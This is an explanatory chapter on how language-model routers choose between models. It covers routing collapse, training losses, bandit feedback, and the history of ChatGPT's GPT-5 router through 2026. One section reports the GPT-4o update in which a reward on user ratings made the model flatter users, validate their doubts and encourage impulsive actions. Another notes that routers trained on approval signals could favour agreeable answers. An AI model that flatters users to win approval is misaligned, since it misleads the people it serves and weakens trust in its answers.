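Benchmarks differ in subject, difficulty and typical answer length, so a router can do well by recognizing which benchmark a question came from and sending every question from that benchmark to the same model. This strategy, semantic matching, is easier than judging questions individually because a question's wording usually reveals its source.

Wang and colleagues measured how well a question's source benchmark predicts the router's choice, using a score that is about zero if the source doesn't predict the choice and 1 if it determines the choice completely. Every commercial setting except Orca's scored between 0.36 and 0.79. A hypothetical router that escalates by true difficulty scored between 0.19 and 0.31, because some benchmarks are harder than others. Within a single benchmark, the commercial routers' choices had little to do with difficulty.

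Part of the advantage of routing by source comes from answer length, so the lead over random choice described earlier disappeared when the test charged average costs. A router can easily find cheap escalations by recognizing a benchmark with short answers.

Such a router may also fail on ordinary traffic. If the mathematics questions in its training data are hard, it learns to send all mathematics to the strong model, even a request for 17 percent of 2,340. If they are easy, it learns to send difficult proofs to the weak model.

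Routing by subject would make sense if different models were best at different subjects. In CARROT's data, which comes from older and more varied models, routing by source beat routing by difficulty. Wang and colleagues found little specialization among their 26 newer models. Describing each model by eight traits in addition to its general ability reduced the error in predicting its results only from 0.27 to 0.24. Even so, routing by source uses more information than some trained routers do, because those routers learn little beyond which models are best overall.

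### Hopeless questions and a revised evaluation

If every correct answer has the same value, a router should leave questions that neither model can solve to the cheap model, because escalating them costs money and changes nothing. Spending that money on questions of medium difficulty produces more correct answers and so helps more users. On this assumption, difficulty blindness is a sensible way to use the budget. The router that escalated the hardest questions lost 6.4 points, which is 64 fewer correct answers per thousand questions.

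Wang and colleagues reply that users would want the more capable model to try, and would ask it themselves if they knew a weaker one had answered. This is a value judgement that they don't test, and they mark the part of their method that depends on it as optional.

The revised evaluation divides the test questions into a hard band, the 26 percent that at least half of the models fail, and an easy band. A good router sends as many hard questions as possible to the strong model, and the evaluation ignores the cost and correctness of the answers. On the easy band, a good router gets many answers right at low cost. The evaluation also uses each model's average cost instead of the actual cost of each answer, which removes the reward for choosing questions with short answers. It tests difficulty predictions within each benchmark, so a router can't score well just by recognizing which benchmark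 a question came from.

The strongest reason for the new treatment of hard questions is that right-or-wrong labels ignore partial success. A proof with one gap is more useful than a page of nonsense, but both count as failures. If strong models tend to fail in more useful ways, escalating to them has value that the usual score doesn't measure. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that partial credit could measure this value but say it is hard to assign.

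Without such a measure, the revised score can reward wasteful spending. On the hard band, Opus 5 led Gemini 3.7 Flash by 7.2 ± 7.6 percentage points, so the data don't establish that it did better. A router would still get full marks for sending every hard question to Opus 5, at about 25 times the price of Flash. Even a user who wanted the better model to try might not want to pay that much.

Using average costs is also a judgement, although the paper treats it as following from the analysis because a router chooses the model but not the length of the answer. But an operator pays for the actual tokens, so predicting which answers will be long helps a router estimate the bill. A router that ignores length treats users with long and short problems alike when it assigns the strong model. That may be fair, but it isn't the cheapest way to get a given number of correct answers.

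Wang and colleagues also built a router to fit their own evaluation. It predicts each question's difficulty and sends those above a threshold to Opus 5 and the rest to Gemini 3.7 Flash. It avoided all four patterns, but its accuracy was no better than random choice. When it had trained on similar questions, it sent more of the hard band to Opus 5 than the random router did at almost any budget. On unfamiliar categories, most of that advantage fell within the margin of error.

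Elbakoury and colleagues give an example of how a router can make accurate predictions and still be of little use. Suppose a cheap model is right 90 percent of the time, an expensive one is right 99 percent of the time, and the requests give no clue to which ones the cheap model will get wrong. A router that predicts 0.90 for every request is perfectly calibrated. But to reach 98 percent accuracy, it has to send 89 percent of requests to the expensive model. Even if that model costs 25 times as much as the cheap one, this saves only about a tenth of what it would cost to send it every request. A router saves money by distinguishing the requests the cheap model will get right from those it will get wrong, and average accuracy does not measure that ability.

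### When hard questions carry higher stakes

The case for leaving hard questions to the weak model depends on giving every answer equal weight. If a correct answer to request x is worth w(x), the router should escalate when

w(x) × (gain in probability of a correct answer) ≥ λ × (extra cost)

In the Rasch example, the gain from escalating is 0.46 at difficulty 1 and 0.10 at difficulty 4. If both escalations cost the same, the harder question should be escalated first when a correct answer to it is worth more than about 4.6 times as much as a correct answer to the easier one. If the harder question also needs ten times as many tokens, that ratio rises to about 46. Advice that could prevent a dangerous drug interaction could reasonably be worth that much more, but a slightly better poem is unlikely to be.

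A question's stakes are separate from its difficulty. A chess puzzle may defeat most models without mattering much, while the question about ibuprofen may be easy for a strong model and dangerous for a weak one to get wrong. A rule that escalates every hard question would spend money on the puzzle and might miss the ibuprofen question. The operator has to estimate the stakes separately because an answer key doesn't include them.

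Elbakoury and colleagues show how an average can hide a consistent failure. In their example, the expensive model is always right, and the cheap one is right on 99 percent of requests. The other 1 percent are all questions about one type of medication interaction. A router that sends every request to the cheap model meets a target of 99 percent of the expensive model's quality, but everyone who asks about that type of interaction gets a wrong answer.

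One remedy is to set a minimum quality for each important group of requests. This protects the medication questions only if the operator has thought to make them a group, and bad answers can still hide behind good ones within it. Another is to minimize cost plus a penalty for falling short:

cost + γ × max(0, minimum quality − predicted quality)

Here γ is the price per unit of shortfall in quality, unrelated to the gamma statistic above. In the ibuprofen example, model A costs 1 cent and has a 0.50 chance of being right, while model C costs 10 cents and has a 0.90 chance. With a minimum of 0.90, A falls short by 0.40. C is the better choice only if γ is above 22.5 cents, because 22.5 × 0.40 equals the 9 cents that A saves. If γ is lower, the router still chooses A despite the shortfall. Where a strong model is essential, Elbakoury and colleagues recommend a fixed rule that always uses it.

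If no model in the pool can answer a question correctly, neither a larger weight on correctness nor a fixed rule will produce a correct answer. When the question is medical, the best reply may then be to admit uncertainty and refer the user to a pharmacist. Right-or-wrong labels score that reply zero, the same as a confident mistake, because they measure correctness and not harm.

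## Why trained routers fall back on a default model

Training finds a rule that scores well on the target, and the easiest such rule to learn is often to pick the same model nearly every time. *When Routing Collapses* (2026) named this "routing collapse". It found that as budgets grew, routers chose the most expensive model more often, even when cheaper ones were good enough. Routers can also default to a cheap model, depending on the labels they are trained on.

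*RLCascadeRouter* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the Hybrid LLM design to choose between GPT-5 and a Qwen3 model that cost about one eighteenth as much. The router's scores on all ten benchmarks were identical to GPT-5's, and its total cost was within 0.2 percent of GPT-5's. It appears to have defaulted to GPT-5, even though the Qwen model scored at least 6 points higher on two of the benchmarks. A very strict quality threshold could have the same effect, so training may not be the only cause.

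### Twenty-one routers with similar scores

*The Routing Plateau* compared 21 routers on five benchmarks, with pools of 9 to 112 models. The routers included CARROT, Zooter, Prompt-to-Leaderboard and a simple method, kNN, which finds the most similar training requests and picks the model that did best on them. When cost was ignored, the top five routers on each benchmark differed by an average of 0.22 percentage points, and kNN was at or near the top on all five benchmarks. Even the best router versions were 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle.

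On RouterBench, two of the routers scored exactly 80.27 percent with at least three different text encoders (the models that turn a request into numbers). The identical scores suggest that they sent every question to one model, probably the best fixed one. The highest average for any router was 80.39 percent, so learning to route apparently gained about a tenth of a point over that model. The pool of 112 models left more room for improvement. The best router there beat the best fixed model by about 7 points but was still 30 points behind the oracle.

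In the study, a question is hard if only a few models answer it correctly, such as one to three out of nine. Depending on the benchmark, routers chose a wrong model 5.3 to 12.1 times as often on hard questions as on easy ones. Hard questions were a minority of every benchmark but accounted for 53 to 81 percent of the routers' shortfall against the oracle.

Part of that ratio follows from the definition. A router choosing at random among nine models would be wrong 78 percent of the time when two of them are right and 11 percent of the time when eight are right. Its error rate would be seven times as high on the first kind of question.

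The routers' choices are better evidence of a default. On hard questions, correct answers were spread fairly evenly across the models, but the routers picked the model with the best overall record far more often than any other. They also picked the models in nearly the same proportions on hard questions as on all questions. On the benchmark with nine models, kNN got 34 percent of the hard questions right, while a random pick would get between 11 and 33 percent.

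The default isn't always a single model. On CARROT's data, some pairs of routers disagreed on up to 70 percent of requests, but the typical difference in accuracy was only about 0.3 points. Each router got some questions right that the other got wrong, and these differences largely cancelled out.

Better training helped only a little. Raising the number of training questions from 23,000 to 302,000, using a larger encoder and adapting it to the task improved eight routers by an average of 1.24 points, which still left them 13.27 points behind the oracle. Luck doesn't explain much of the gap. When the researchers ran each model ten times and took the majority result, the oracle's score fell only from 82.7 to 81.7 percent. They suggest that the request alone may contain too little information, and that routers may need to see part of a model's answer.

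### How a default lowers the loss

Garg and Sagtani trained three routers on 12,000 Alpaca instructions, each labelled with the cheapest of four Gemma models that satisfied the judge. The smallest model was the correct label for 79.3 percent of the instructions, and the three larger models for 10.0, 6.5 and 4.2 percent.

The usual loss for such labels is cross-entropy, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the router gave to the correct label. A router that gives all four models a probability of 25 percent has a loss of −ln 0.25, or 1.386. A router that ignores the request and always predicts the label shares has a loss of

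−(0.793 ln 0.793 + 0.100 ln 0.100 + 0.065 ln 0.065 + 0.042 ln 0.042) ≈ 0.725

Learning four numbers nearly halves the loss, and no other fixed set of probabilities does better. If the router then picks the most probable label, it chooses the smallest model every time and matches 79.3 percent of the labels.

A router can learn how requests differ without changing which model it chooses. Suppose the smallest model is the correct label for 90 percent of short requests and 55 percent of long ones. Learning to predict this difference lowers the router's loss, but the smallest model is still the most probable label in both groups, so the router chooses it for every request, including the 45 percent of long ones that need a larger model.

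All three of Garg and Sagtani's routers behaved nearly this way. Two used simple features such as length and punctuation, and the third was a retrained language model, DistilBERT. They matched 79.27, 79.30 and 79.40 percent of the test labels and almost never chose a larger model correctly.

Garg and Sagtani then replaced the features with random numbers and, in a separate test, shuffled the labels so that they no longer matched their requests. Both routers reached 79.30 percent accuracy. Garg and Sagtani conclude that the label shares alone caused the collapse. The tests show that a router can reach this accuracy without any information about requests, but the requests may still have contained useful information, because a router can learn something about them without choosing different models.

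Request length influenced the routers' predictions more than any other feature, and Garg and Sagtani describe the routers as sorting requests by length instead of difficulty. But length can't have changed many of the routers' choices, because their accuracy stayed between 79.27 and 79.30 percent whether they used all the features, only length, or everything except length.

They also report 621 errors from choosing too small a model and one from choosing too large a model. The 622 errors correspond to an accuracy of 79.27 percent on the 3,000 Alpaca test requests. The loss does not distinguish between the two kinds of error, although the first can leave a user without the right answer and the second only costs the operator money.

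The router's reported accuracy was 39.2 percent on the medical test MedQA, compared with 78.7 percent on Alpaca, but it probably behaved the same way on both. The smallest model got full marks on 38.1 percent of MedQA questions, or 39.3 percent of those that at least one of the four models solved, so always choosing it would give almost exactly the reported accuracy. One question asked which supplement to recommend for a five-day-old breastfed boy. The router sent it to the smallest model, which answered "Rickets", the disease that the supplement prevents. The two largest models answered correctly.

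### Why other routers default to the expensive model

Garg and Sagtani used the cheapest adequate model as the label, which made the smallest model the natural default. When labels instead include every model's score, the default tends to be the model with the highest average score.

Suppose a strong and a weak model are tested on the same 100 requests. Both answer 65 correctly, only the strong one answers another 15, only the weak one answers another 5, and neither can answer the last 15. The strong model is right 80 percent of the time and the weak one 70 percent. If nothing in the requests indicates which group they belong to, a router minimizes its squared error by predicting 0.80 for the strong model and 0.70 for the weak one on every request. A router that ignores cost then sends all 100 requests to the strong model, although only 15 need it.

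Real benchmarks can be more lopsided. *LLMRank* (Agrawal and Gupta, 2025) reports that GPT-4 was the cheapest model with the top score on 2.0 percent of RouterBench prompts, compared with 28.9 percent for the small Mistral 7B.

*When LLM Routers Overpay* (Lai, Chen and Ye, 2026) traces routers' preference for expensive models to the models' average scores. Lai and colleagues split each score into the model's average over all requests and a part that varies with the request. On their measure, where 50 percent means no preference, a router trained to predict scores preferred expensive models 97.6 percent of the time. Using only the averages raised this to 98.6 percent, while using only the varying part lowered it to 46.0 percent. kNN and a router trained on rankings showed a similar pattern. An earlier version of the study, *When Routing Collapses*, attributed the preference to small prediction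 errors, which can reverse the order of two closely matched models, but random errors should favour the cheap model as often as the expensive one.

### Remedies and their measured gains

**Rebalanced losses.** Giving errors on rare labels more weight stops a router from keeping its loss low just by predicting the common label. When Garg and Sagtani did this, their router correctly identified 47.1, 13.3, 9.3 and 54.8 percent of the requests labelled for each model, from smallest to largest. Overall accuracy fell to 41.6 percent. They take this as evidence that the task is learnable, but the evidence is weak because the four rates average 31 percent, and random guessing would average 25.

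Giving every label equal weight doesn't account for how serious each error is. Suppose a wrong answer has a penalty of 10 and using an unnecessarily large model has a penalty of 1. In the invented example, sending a long request to the smallest model has an expected penalty of 0.45 × 10 = 4.5. Sending it to the largest has a penalty of at most 1 if that model answers correctly. The largest model is then the better choice, even though the smallest is the more probable label.

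**Averaged labels.** *Breaking the Tie* (2026) attributes collapse to noisy labels for individual requests and replaces them with averages over groups of similar requests. It reports higher accuracy than competing routers. Zooter, which also averages its labels, had the highest mean accuracy in *The Routing Plateau*, but it beat kNN by only 0.06 points.

Ranking losses train a router to put models in the right order. Agrawal and Gupta combined a ranking loss with ordinary score prediction. Their router scored 84.3 percent on RouterBench, compared with 81.2 for GPT-4, at about a third of the cost. When Lai and colleagues trained it on 40 percent of the data and retested it, it never matched the best fixed model. With 80 percent, it matched that model at 88 percent of the cost.

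Lai and colleagues' own router, EquiRouter, also learns from pairs of models. It prefers the more accurate model, or the cheaper one if they are equally accurate. For a preferred model i and another model j with scores sᵢ and sⱼ, the loss is

ln(1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

The loss decreases as the preferred model's lead in score grows. EquiRouter combines this loss with score prediction. The table shows the routers' cost when they matched the best fixed model's performance, as a percentage of that model's cost.

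| Benchmark | EquiRouter | EquiRouter without the preference for cheaper models | Best competing router |
|---|---|---|---|
| RouterBench | 89.1 | 89.3 | 97.5 |
| MMR-Bench (includes images) | 87.8 | 88.8 | 99.0 |
| MixInstruct | 95.2 | 96.7 | 96.5 |
| RouterEval | 77.8 | 78.8 | 87.2 |

The preference for cheaper models saved at most 1.5 percentage points. The ranking loss mattered more. Without it, the router failed to match the best fixed model on three of the four benchmarks. EquiRouter's advantage also depends on the data. With 60 percent of RouterBench used for training, two older routers matched the best fixed model at a lower cost than EquiRouter did. *The Routing Plateau* tested EquiRouter separately and found that its mean accuracy was 0.22 points below Zooter's.

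**Training on the decision itself.** Huang and colleagues give an example of how more accurate predictions can lead to worse choices. Suppose calling another model is worth 0.10 and stopping is worth 0. If the router predicts −0.10 and 0, its total squared error is 0.04, but it wrongly stops. If it predicts 0.25 and 0.15, its error is larger, at 0.045, but it correctly calls another model.

Huang and colleagues instead train their router by reinforcement learning, using the score and cost that result from its choices. It can call up to three models and reads each answer before deciding whether to continue. At an average score of about 59 percent, it cost 34 percent less than the strongest competing router, and at about 67 percent it cost 21 percent less. Some of this advantage may come from seeing answers, which ordinary routers can't do. To test the learned stopping rule separately, they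 replaced it with a quality estimate and a threshold. When they weighted performance and cost equally, the average score fell from 61.9 to 61.2 percent at nearly the same cost, so learning when to stop helped only slightly.

### When a default is the right answer

If one model is at least as good as the others on every request and costs no more, a router should always choose it. A default can also be sensible when one model nearly meets both conditions, as Gemini 3.7 Flash did in the test of commercial routers.

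A default can be the best available rule even when models have different strengths. The oracle in *The Routing Plateau* beat the best fixed model by 11.4 to 37.2 points, so no single model in those pools was best on every request. But a router can use such differences only if the request contains some clue to them. In the example with 100 requests, a router without any clues gets the most correct answers by always choosing the strong model.

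Overpaying can also follow directly from the target. If the cost weight λ is zero, a correct answer from an expensive model is worth as much as one from a cheap model, so the target doesn't reward saving money. Raising λ may only switch the router from one default model to another. If the strong model in the example costs 9 cents more than the weak one, a router that predicts 0.80 for the strong model and 0.70 for the weak one on every request always chooses the strong model when λ is below about 0.011 for each cent, and always chooses the weak one when λ is above that.

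A default model is hardest to justify when it performs well on average but badly on an important group of requests. On MedQA, always using the smallest Gemma model instead of the second-largest would lose many correct answers. A router can avoid most of that loss by identifying which questions are medical, without judging how difficult each one is. Garg and Sagtani recommend a filter that sends such questions to the second-largest model by default. This filter is as crude as the subject matching in many commercial routers, but it would keep the ibuprofen question away from the smallest model.

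## Routers trained on user behaviour: the ChatGPT router

A company with a popular chatbot can train a router on user behaviour, without hiring anyone to grade answers. The best-known example is ChatGPT. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 in ChatGPT as a fast model, a slower model that reasons before it answers, and a router that chose between them. The router chose based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it would need and any explicit instruction, such as "think hard about this". When users reached their usage limits, ChatGPT switched to smaller versions of the two models.

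In the GPT-5 system card, a document on the models' design and safety, OpenAI stated that it trained the router continuously on three signals: when users switched models, how often they preferred a response, and measured correctness. It did not explain how it weighted or recorded these signals. The invented numbers below show what such signals can reward, not what OpenAI's router learned.

### What each signal rewards

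It is easy to record when a user switches models. The router probably should have escalated if someone gets a fast answer and then sends the same question to the reasoning model, and probably should not have escalated if someone abandons the reasoning model for a quick answer. A router trained only on switches would learn to make choices that users don't override.

But users can accept the router's choice of model even when it doesn't serve them well. At launch, only paying subscribers had a menu for choosing a model, so the data on switching came mostly from them. People also switch for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as preferring another model's personality or wanting to save their allowance of reasoning messages.

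Errors that users don't notice are a bigger problem. Suppose the fast model is wrong on 15 percent of questions about drug interactions, and one in ten of the users who get a wrong answer notices and switches, so 1.5 percent of all users switch. Suppose also that the reasoning model is wrong on only 5 percent of these questions but takes a minute to answer, and 8 percent of users lose patience and switch to the fast model. The fast model then has the lower switch rate, although it is wrong three times as often.

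Preference rates could come from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, or from users' choices when ChatGPT shows two answers and asks which is better. Either source would reward much the same qualities as Arena's votes, including a reassuring tone and, as experiments on sycophancy suggest, agreement with the user. But someone rating a single answer after a two-minute wait may mark it down for the delay, while someone comparing two finished answers may ignore how long each took.

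Measured correctness should counteract these biases, but live conversations rarely come with reference answers to check responses against. If OpenAI measures correctness mainly in mathematics and programming, the router can learn to escalate those requests accurately while its routing of medical questions still depends on user behaviour.

The weights on the signals determine which model the router favours when the signals disagree. The table continues the drug example. It shows the share of users who don't switch away from each model, the share who prefer its answer, and the share of its answers that are correct.

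| Signal (invented figures) | Fast model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Users who don't switch | 0.985 | 0.920 |
| Users who prefer the answer | 0.550 | 0.450 |
| Correct answers | 0.850 | 0.950 |
| Total with equal weights | 2.385 | 2.320 |
| Total with correctness counted twice | 3.235 | 3.270 |

The router picks the fast model if the weights are equal and the reasoning model if correctness counts twice. Without knowing the weights OpenAI used, nobody outside the company can tell which version is closer to its actual router.

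### Learning only from the model that answered

A router in a live product normally gets feedback only on the model it chose. Unlike benchmark results, this feedback doesn't show whether the other model would have done better. It is called partial feedback, or bandit feedback, after the gambler who learns what a slot machine pays only by playing it.

When a router only gets feedback on the model it chose, an unlucky early sample can lead it to keep choosing the worse model. Suppose that on some type of request, the fast model satisfies 70 percent of users and the reasoning model 80 percent. The router tries each model ten times, and the fast model succeeds seven times but the reasoning model only six. A model with an 80 percent success rate would succeed six times or fewer in about one of every eight sets of ten tries. If the router then always picks the model with the better record, it sends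 every request to the fast model. Its estimate for the fast model becomes more precise, but its estimate for the reasoning model stays at 60 percent. For every thousand requests, users get 100 fewer satisfactory answers on average than they would from the reasoning model, and the router cannot detect this because it collects no new data on that model.

The opposite mistake, overrating a model, tends to correct itself because the router keeps using that model and collecting data that lowers the estimate.

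The usual remedy is exploration, which means sometimes choosing a model that doesn't currently look best. Suppose the router sends 5 percent of these requests to the reasoning model. After 400 requests, that model has had 20 more tries. If 16 succeed, its success rate rises to 22 out of 30, or 73 percent, and the router starts choosing it by default. From then on, sending 5 percent of requests to the fast model loses only about 5 satisfactory answers per thousand requests. More refined methods add a bonus to the score of any model with few tries, so they explore mainly where the router's estimates are uncertain.

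Exploration also lets a company evaluate a new router on old data, as long as it recorded the probability of each choice. For every logged request k on which the new router would have made the same choice, the company divides the outcome rₖ by the probability pₖ of that choice. It then adds up the results and divides by the total number of requests, n:

estimated success rate = (1/n) · Σ rₖ / pₖ

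Suppose the log holds 1,000 requests, and the old router sent 50 of them to the reasoning model, each with probability 0.05. If 40 of those succeeded, the estimated success rate of always using that model is (40 / 0.05) / 1,000, or 80 percent. If the old router never chose the reasoning model, the log has no outcomes from which to estimate that rate.

*Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) trains a router called BaRP under this restriction. The training data includes every model's result, but BaRP receives only the result of the model it picks. It also takes a setting for the relative importance of quality and cost, so an operator can adjust the balance without retraining. BaRP beat routers trained on complete records by at least 12.46 percent and the largest single model by at least 2.45 percent. BaRP had less information than the other routers, so its advantage must come from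 something else, perhaps from being trained directly on the results of its choices. The experiment used benchmark scores as feedback, which are less noisy than clicks and model switches from real users. Exploring on real users also means giving some of them an answer that the router expects to be worse.

OpenAI has not said whether ChatGPT's router explored by sometimes sending requests to a model other than the one it rated best. Users who switched models provided some of the same information, because switching showed how a second model handled the same request. But most of them were unhappy with the first answer, so their results are weak evidence about users who didn't switch. Showing two models' answers side by side gives better evidence if the company picks the conversations at random.

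### When user approval changed GPT-4o

There is no public evidence that ChatGPT's router made answers more sycophantic. The nearest documented case involves training a model, not a router. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI completed an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

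OpenAI explained the failure on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The other changes included some to memory and training data, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

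OpenAI relied partly on the same kind of approval in its checks before release. The new version did well on standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy among its release checks and released the version.

Training a model on approval changes how it writes, so it can produce flattery that no earlier version would have written. ChatGPT's router could at most have sent every conversation to whichever GPT-5 model flattered more. Testing each model separately would miss a shift toward that model, because neither model would have changed.

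### The launch and the rise in reasoning

The router failed for part of its first day. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the outage of the "autoswitcher" made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) reported the same explanation. Altman's account implies that users noticed the router's absence, but the outage is weak evidence of the router's value because many users were also upset about losing GPT-4o.

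Altman also announced changes to the router's "decision boundary", its threshold for switching models, to give people the right model more often. So OpenAI was adjusting the router by hand within a day of launch, as well as training it on user signals. Altman promised to show which model was answering and to make reasoning easier to select. By August 12, users could choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking, and paying subscribers had GPT-4o back, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*.

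The router brought reasoning models to many people who had never chosen one. Altman reported, in another statement quoted by Willison (2025), that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1 percent to 7 percent. Among subscribers to Plus, the cheaper of the two main paid plans, it had risen from 7 to 24 percent. Users who got even one reasoned answer that day are included, so the figures don't measure the share of messages that reasoning models answered. They also cover only the first few days, when publicity may have led people to select a reasoning model themselves.

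The increase shows that a router can change behaviour that a menu had hardly affected, but not that the router chose well. The Decoder reported that some users suspected OpenAI of using the router to steer costly requests to cheaper models. This could be true despite the increase, because the router could send many requests from people who had never used reasoning to a reasoning model and still deny reasoning to subscribers who had used it often.

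### Why OpenAI withdrew the router

On December 11, 2025, OpenAI stopped automatic switching for users of the free plan and Go, a low-cost subscription. GPT-5.2 Instant, the fast model, became their default, and they had to select Thinking from a menu if they wanted reasoning. OpenAI said in its release note that the change was meant "to maximize choice", but users could already choose a model by hand, and the change removed the option of automatic selection.

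WIRED first reported the rollback in December. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, a person familiar with the matter told WIRED that the router had reduced daily active users because reasoning models could take minutes to answer. OpenAI told WIRED that feedback showed free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience, and that it might bring the router back for them once the technology improved.

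OpenAI did not list daily active users, a business measure, among the router's training signals, and it can move in the opposite direction from them. For example, the router might send a question to the reasoning model, which answers correctly, but only after the user has closed the app. Measured correctness goes up, and the other two signals may not change because the user neither switched models nor rated the answer. If the user doesn't come back the next day, the number of daily active users goes down. People who leave also stop supplying data, so the router continues to learn only from those willing to wait.

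The claim about daily users comes from a single unnamed source, and no figures are public. A week after the launch, Altman told The Verge that ChatGPT was reaching a new high of users every day, according to Futurism. The claim could still be true, because the router could have slowed growth without stopping it, or its effect could have taken longer to appear.

OpenAI's other decisions also suggest that many users cared about speed. In September 2025, it let paying users shorten the reasoning time after some complained of slow answers. In January 2026, it lowered two thinking-time settings for GPT-5.2, saying it had observed that users preferred faster responses. These preferences came from users who could feel the delay but often couldn't check the answer.

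Cost is another plausible motive. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* argues that OpenAI expected many free users to accept the default without checking which model they were using. Altman's figures support this, since fewer than one in a hundred free users used reasoning on a given day before the router began selecting it for them. A cheaper default, quicker answers and more daily users all favoured the same decision, so we can't tell from the decision how much each mattered.

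### Conversations that show distress

In September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that the router would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, as part of an effort to respond better to signs of mental and emotional distress. For these conversations, a safety policy determined the choice of model, even if the user had selected another one.

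Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described the test later that month in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). The system could switch models mid-conversation when sensitive or emotional topics came up. It decided separately for each message, switched only temporarily, and told users which model was active if they asked. Some subscribers objected strongly. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes one who complained of "silent overrides" and argued that adults should be able to choose their own model.

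A safety rule can't rely on the router's ordinary signals alone, because a switch back to GPT-4o after a safety override looks the same in the data as a switch to correct a bad choice. A router trained on switches would learn to stop overriding people who objected, including people in distress who wanted a more agreeable reply. OpenAI has not said whether it excluded these switches from training.

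The routing to reasoning models was short-lived. On October 3, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant and reported that it handled signs of acute distress as well as GPT-5 Thinking did. The system then began sending such conversations to GPT-5 Instant, which answered faster, when someone had selected Auto or a non-reasoning model. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says that more than 170 mental health experts helped with the work. By OpenAI's own measure, the work reduced the number of responses that fell short of the desired behaviour by 65 to 80 percent.

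Gizmodo and The Decoder both noted that the December rollback ended distress routing for free users, and that OpenAI justified this by citing improvements in GPT-5.2 Instant. The practical change may have been smaller than it sounds, because the router had been sending these conversations to the Instant model since October, and in December a newer version of that model became the default for all free users.

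OpenAI has since put more of this work into the models and the information they receive. In May 2026, it described safety summaries, short notes about earlier warning signs in a user's conversations. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious concern. They address a weakness of routing one message at a time, since a message can look harmless without the earlier ones.

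### How ChatGPT selects models in December 2026

Plus and Pro subscribers kept automatic switching for another nine months. OpenAI retired it on September 14, 2026, except for safety switches. The table shows who now decides how much reasoning an ordinary chat gets. It draws on OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, *ChatGPT Business models and limits* and *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*.

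| Plan | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Free and Go | A small model called Luna answers by default. Users can press Think for harder questions. |
| Plus and Pro | Users choose a thinking level, starting with Instant. |
| Business | Users choose a level, but ChatGPT can add reasoning to Instant unless they change a setting. |
| Enterprise and Edu | Users choose a level. Instant no longer switches to a higher one, except possibly in workspaces set up for medical routing. |

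The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT and restricts free users* explains that pressing Think makes Luna reason for longer but doesn't switch to a stronger model. OpenAI's pages are inconsistent about whether free users get the GPT-5.6 or the GPT-6 version of Luna. On the paid plans, one model now handles every level from Instant to Extra High, and only the Pro option uses a different one. So when ChatGPT adds reasoning for a Business user, it is choosing how long the model thinks, not which model answers.

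This largely carries out the GPT-5 system card's plan to combine the fast and reasoning models into one. The models now make some of the decisions that the old router used to make. By November 2025, GPT-5.1 Instant could already reason briefly when a question was hard. Developers still have to train a model to judge when more thought is worthwhile, and user preferences can influence that judgement too.

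ChatGPT may still switch models automatically when a user reaches a usage limit. In October, OpenAI still stated on a help page that ChatGPT could also switch models for safety on Plus and Pro. The December version of the page omits that sentence, but OpenAI does not announce there that the practice has ended.

### Was the router meant to make money?

Six days after the launch, Doug, Patel and colleagues (2025) argued in *GPT-5 Set the Stage for Ad Monetization and the SuperApp* that the router was the most important part of the release. ChatGPT had more than 700 million free users who brought in no revenue. They reasoned that a router that already judged the complexity of each request needed only one more piece of information, the request's commercial value.

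They compared two questions. "Why is the sky blue?" is worth little to an advertiser, and a small model can answer it for almost nothing. A request for the best local drink-driving lawyer could lead to a sale worth thousands of dollars, so OpenAI could afford to spend $50 on computing for ChatGPT to research lawyers and contact them for the user, then take a share of the fee. They thought OpenAI was more likely to earn commissions like this than to sell display advertising, and pointed out that it had just hired Fidji Simo, who had helped build Facebook's advertising business.

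Their proposal amounts to adding a term to the decision rule:

q̂ᵢ(x) − λ · ĉᵢ(x) + μ · v̂ᵢ(x)

Here v̂ᵢ(x) is the revenue OpenAI expects if model i answers, and μ is the weight on that revenue. Suppose the $50 answer makes the user 6 percentage points more likely to hire a lawyer, and the referral fee is $1,000. The expected extra revenue is $60, which more than covers the cost of the answer. A question about ibuprofen and blood pressure tablets brings in almost nothing whichever model answers, so the new term would not make the router more likely to choose the better model. The router would use expensive reasoning on requests that lead to purchases, which are not necessarily those where a wrong answer does the most harm.

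12 Grams of Carbon's *Why are people excited about the GPT-5 router?* accepts that OpenAI needed to make money from free users but denies that the router was the key to doing so. Language models had been able to classify requests for years. Earlier versions of ChatGPT already passed requests for pictures to a separate image model, and hobbyists had been chaining models together since 2020. On this view, OpenAI could have identified valuable requests at any time, with or without a router. William Falcon, the head of Lightning AI, similarly told Fortune (2025) that the idea of using several models together dates to around 2018.

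Later events mostly support the rebuttal. OpenAI did move into shopping in September 2025, when it let users in the United States buy products inside a chat. But it removed the router for free users in December and began testing advertisements on the Free and Go plans two months later. It chooses advertisements partly by what the user is discussing, so it can estimate the commercial interest of a conversation without choosing between models. OpenAI says advertising doesn't influence ChatGPT's answers.

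Doug and colleagues were right that OpenAI would look for revenue from free users' conversations, and they described a training target that a company could build. No public evidence shows that OpenAI ever trained the router on commercial value. OpenAI also removed the router, so it probably did not consider it essential to earning money from free users. A company could still use the commercial value of a request to decide how long a single model should think.

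## What a single quality score leaves out: harm and refusals

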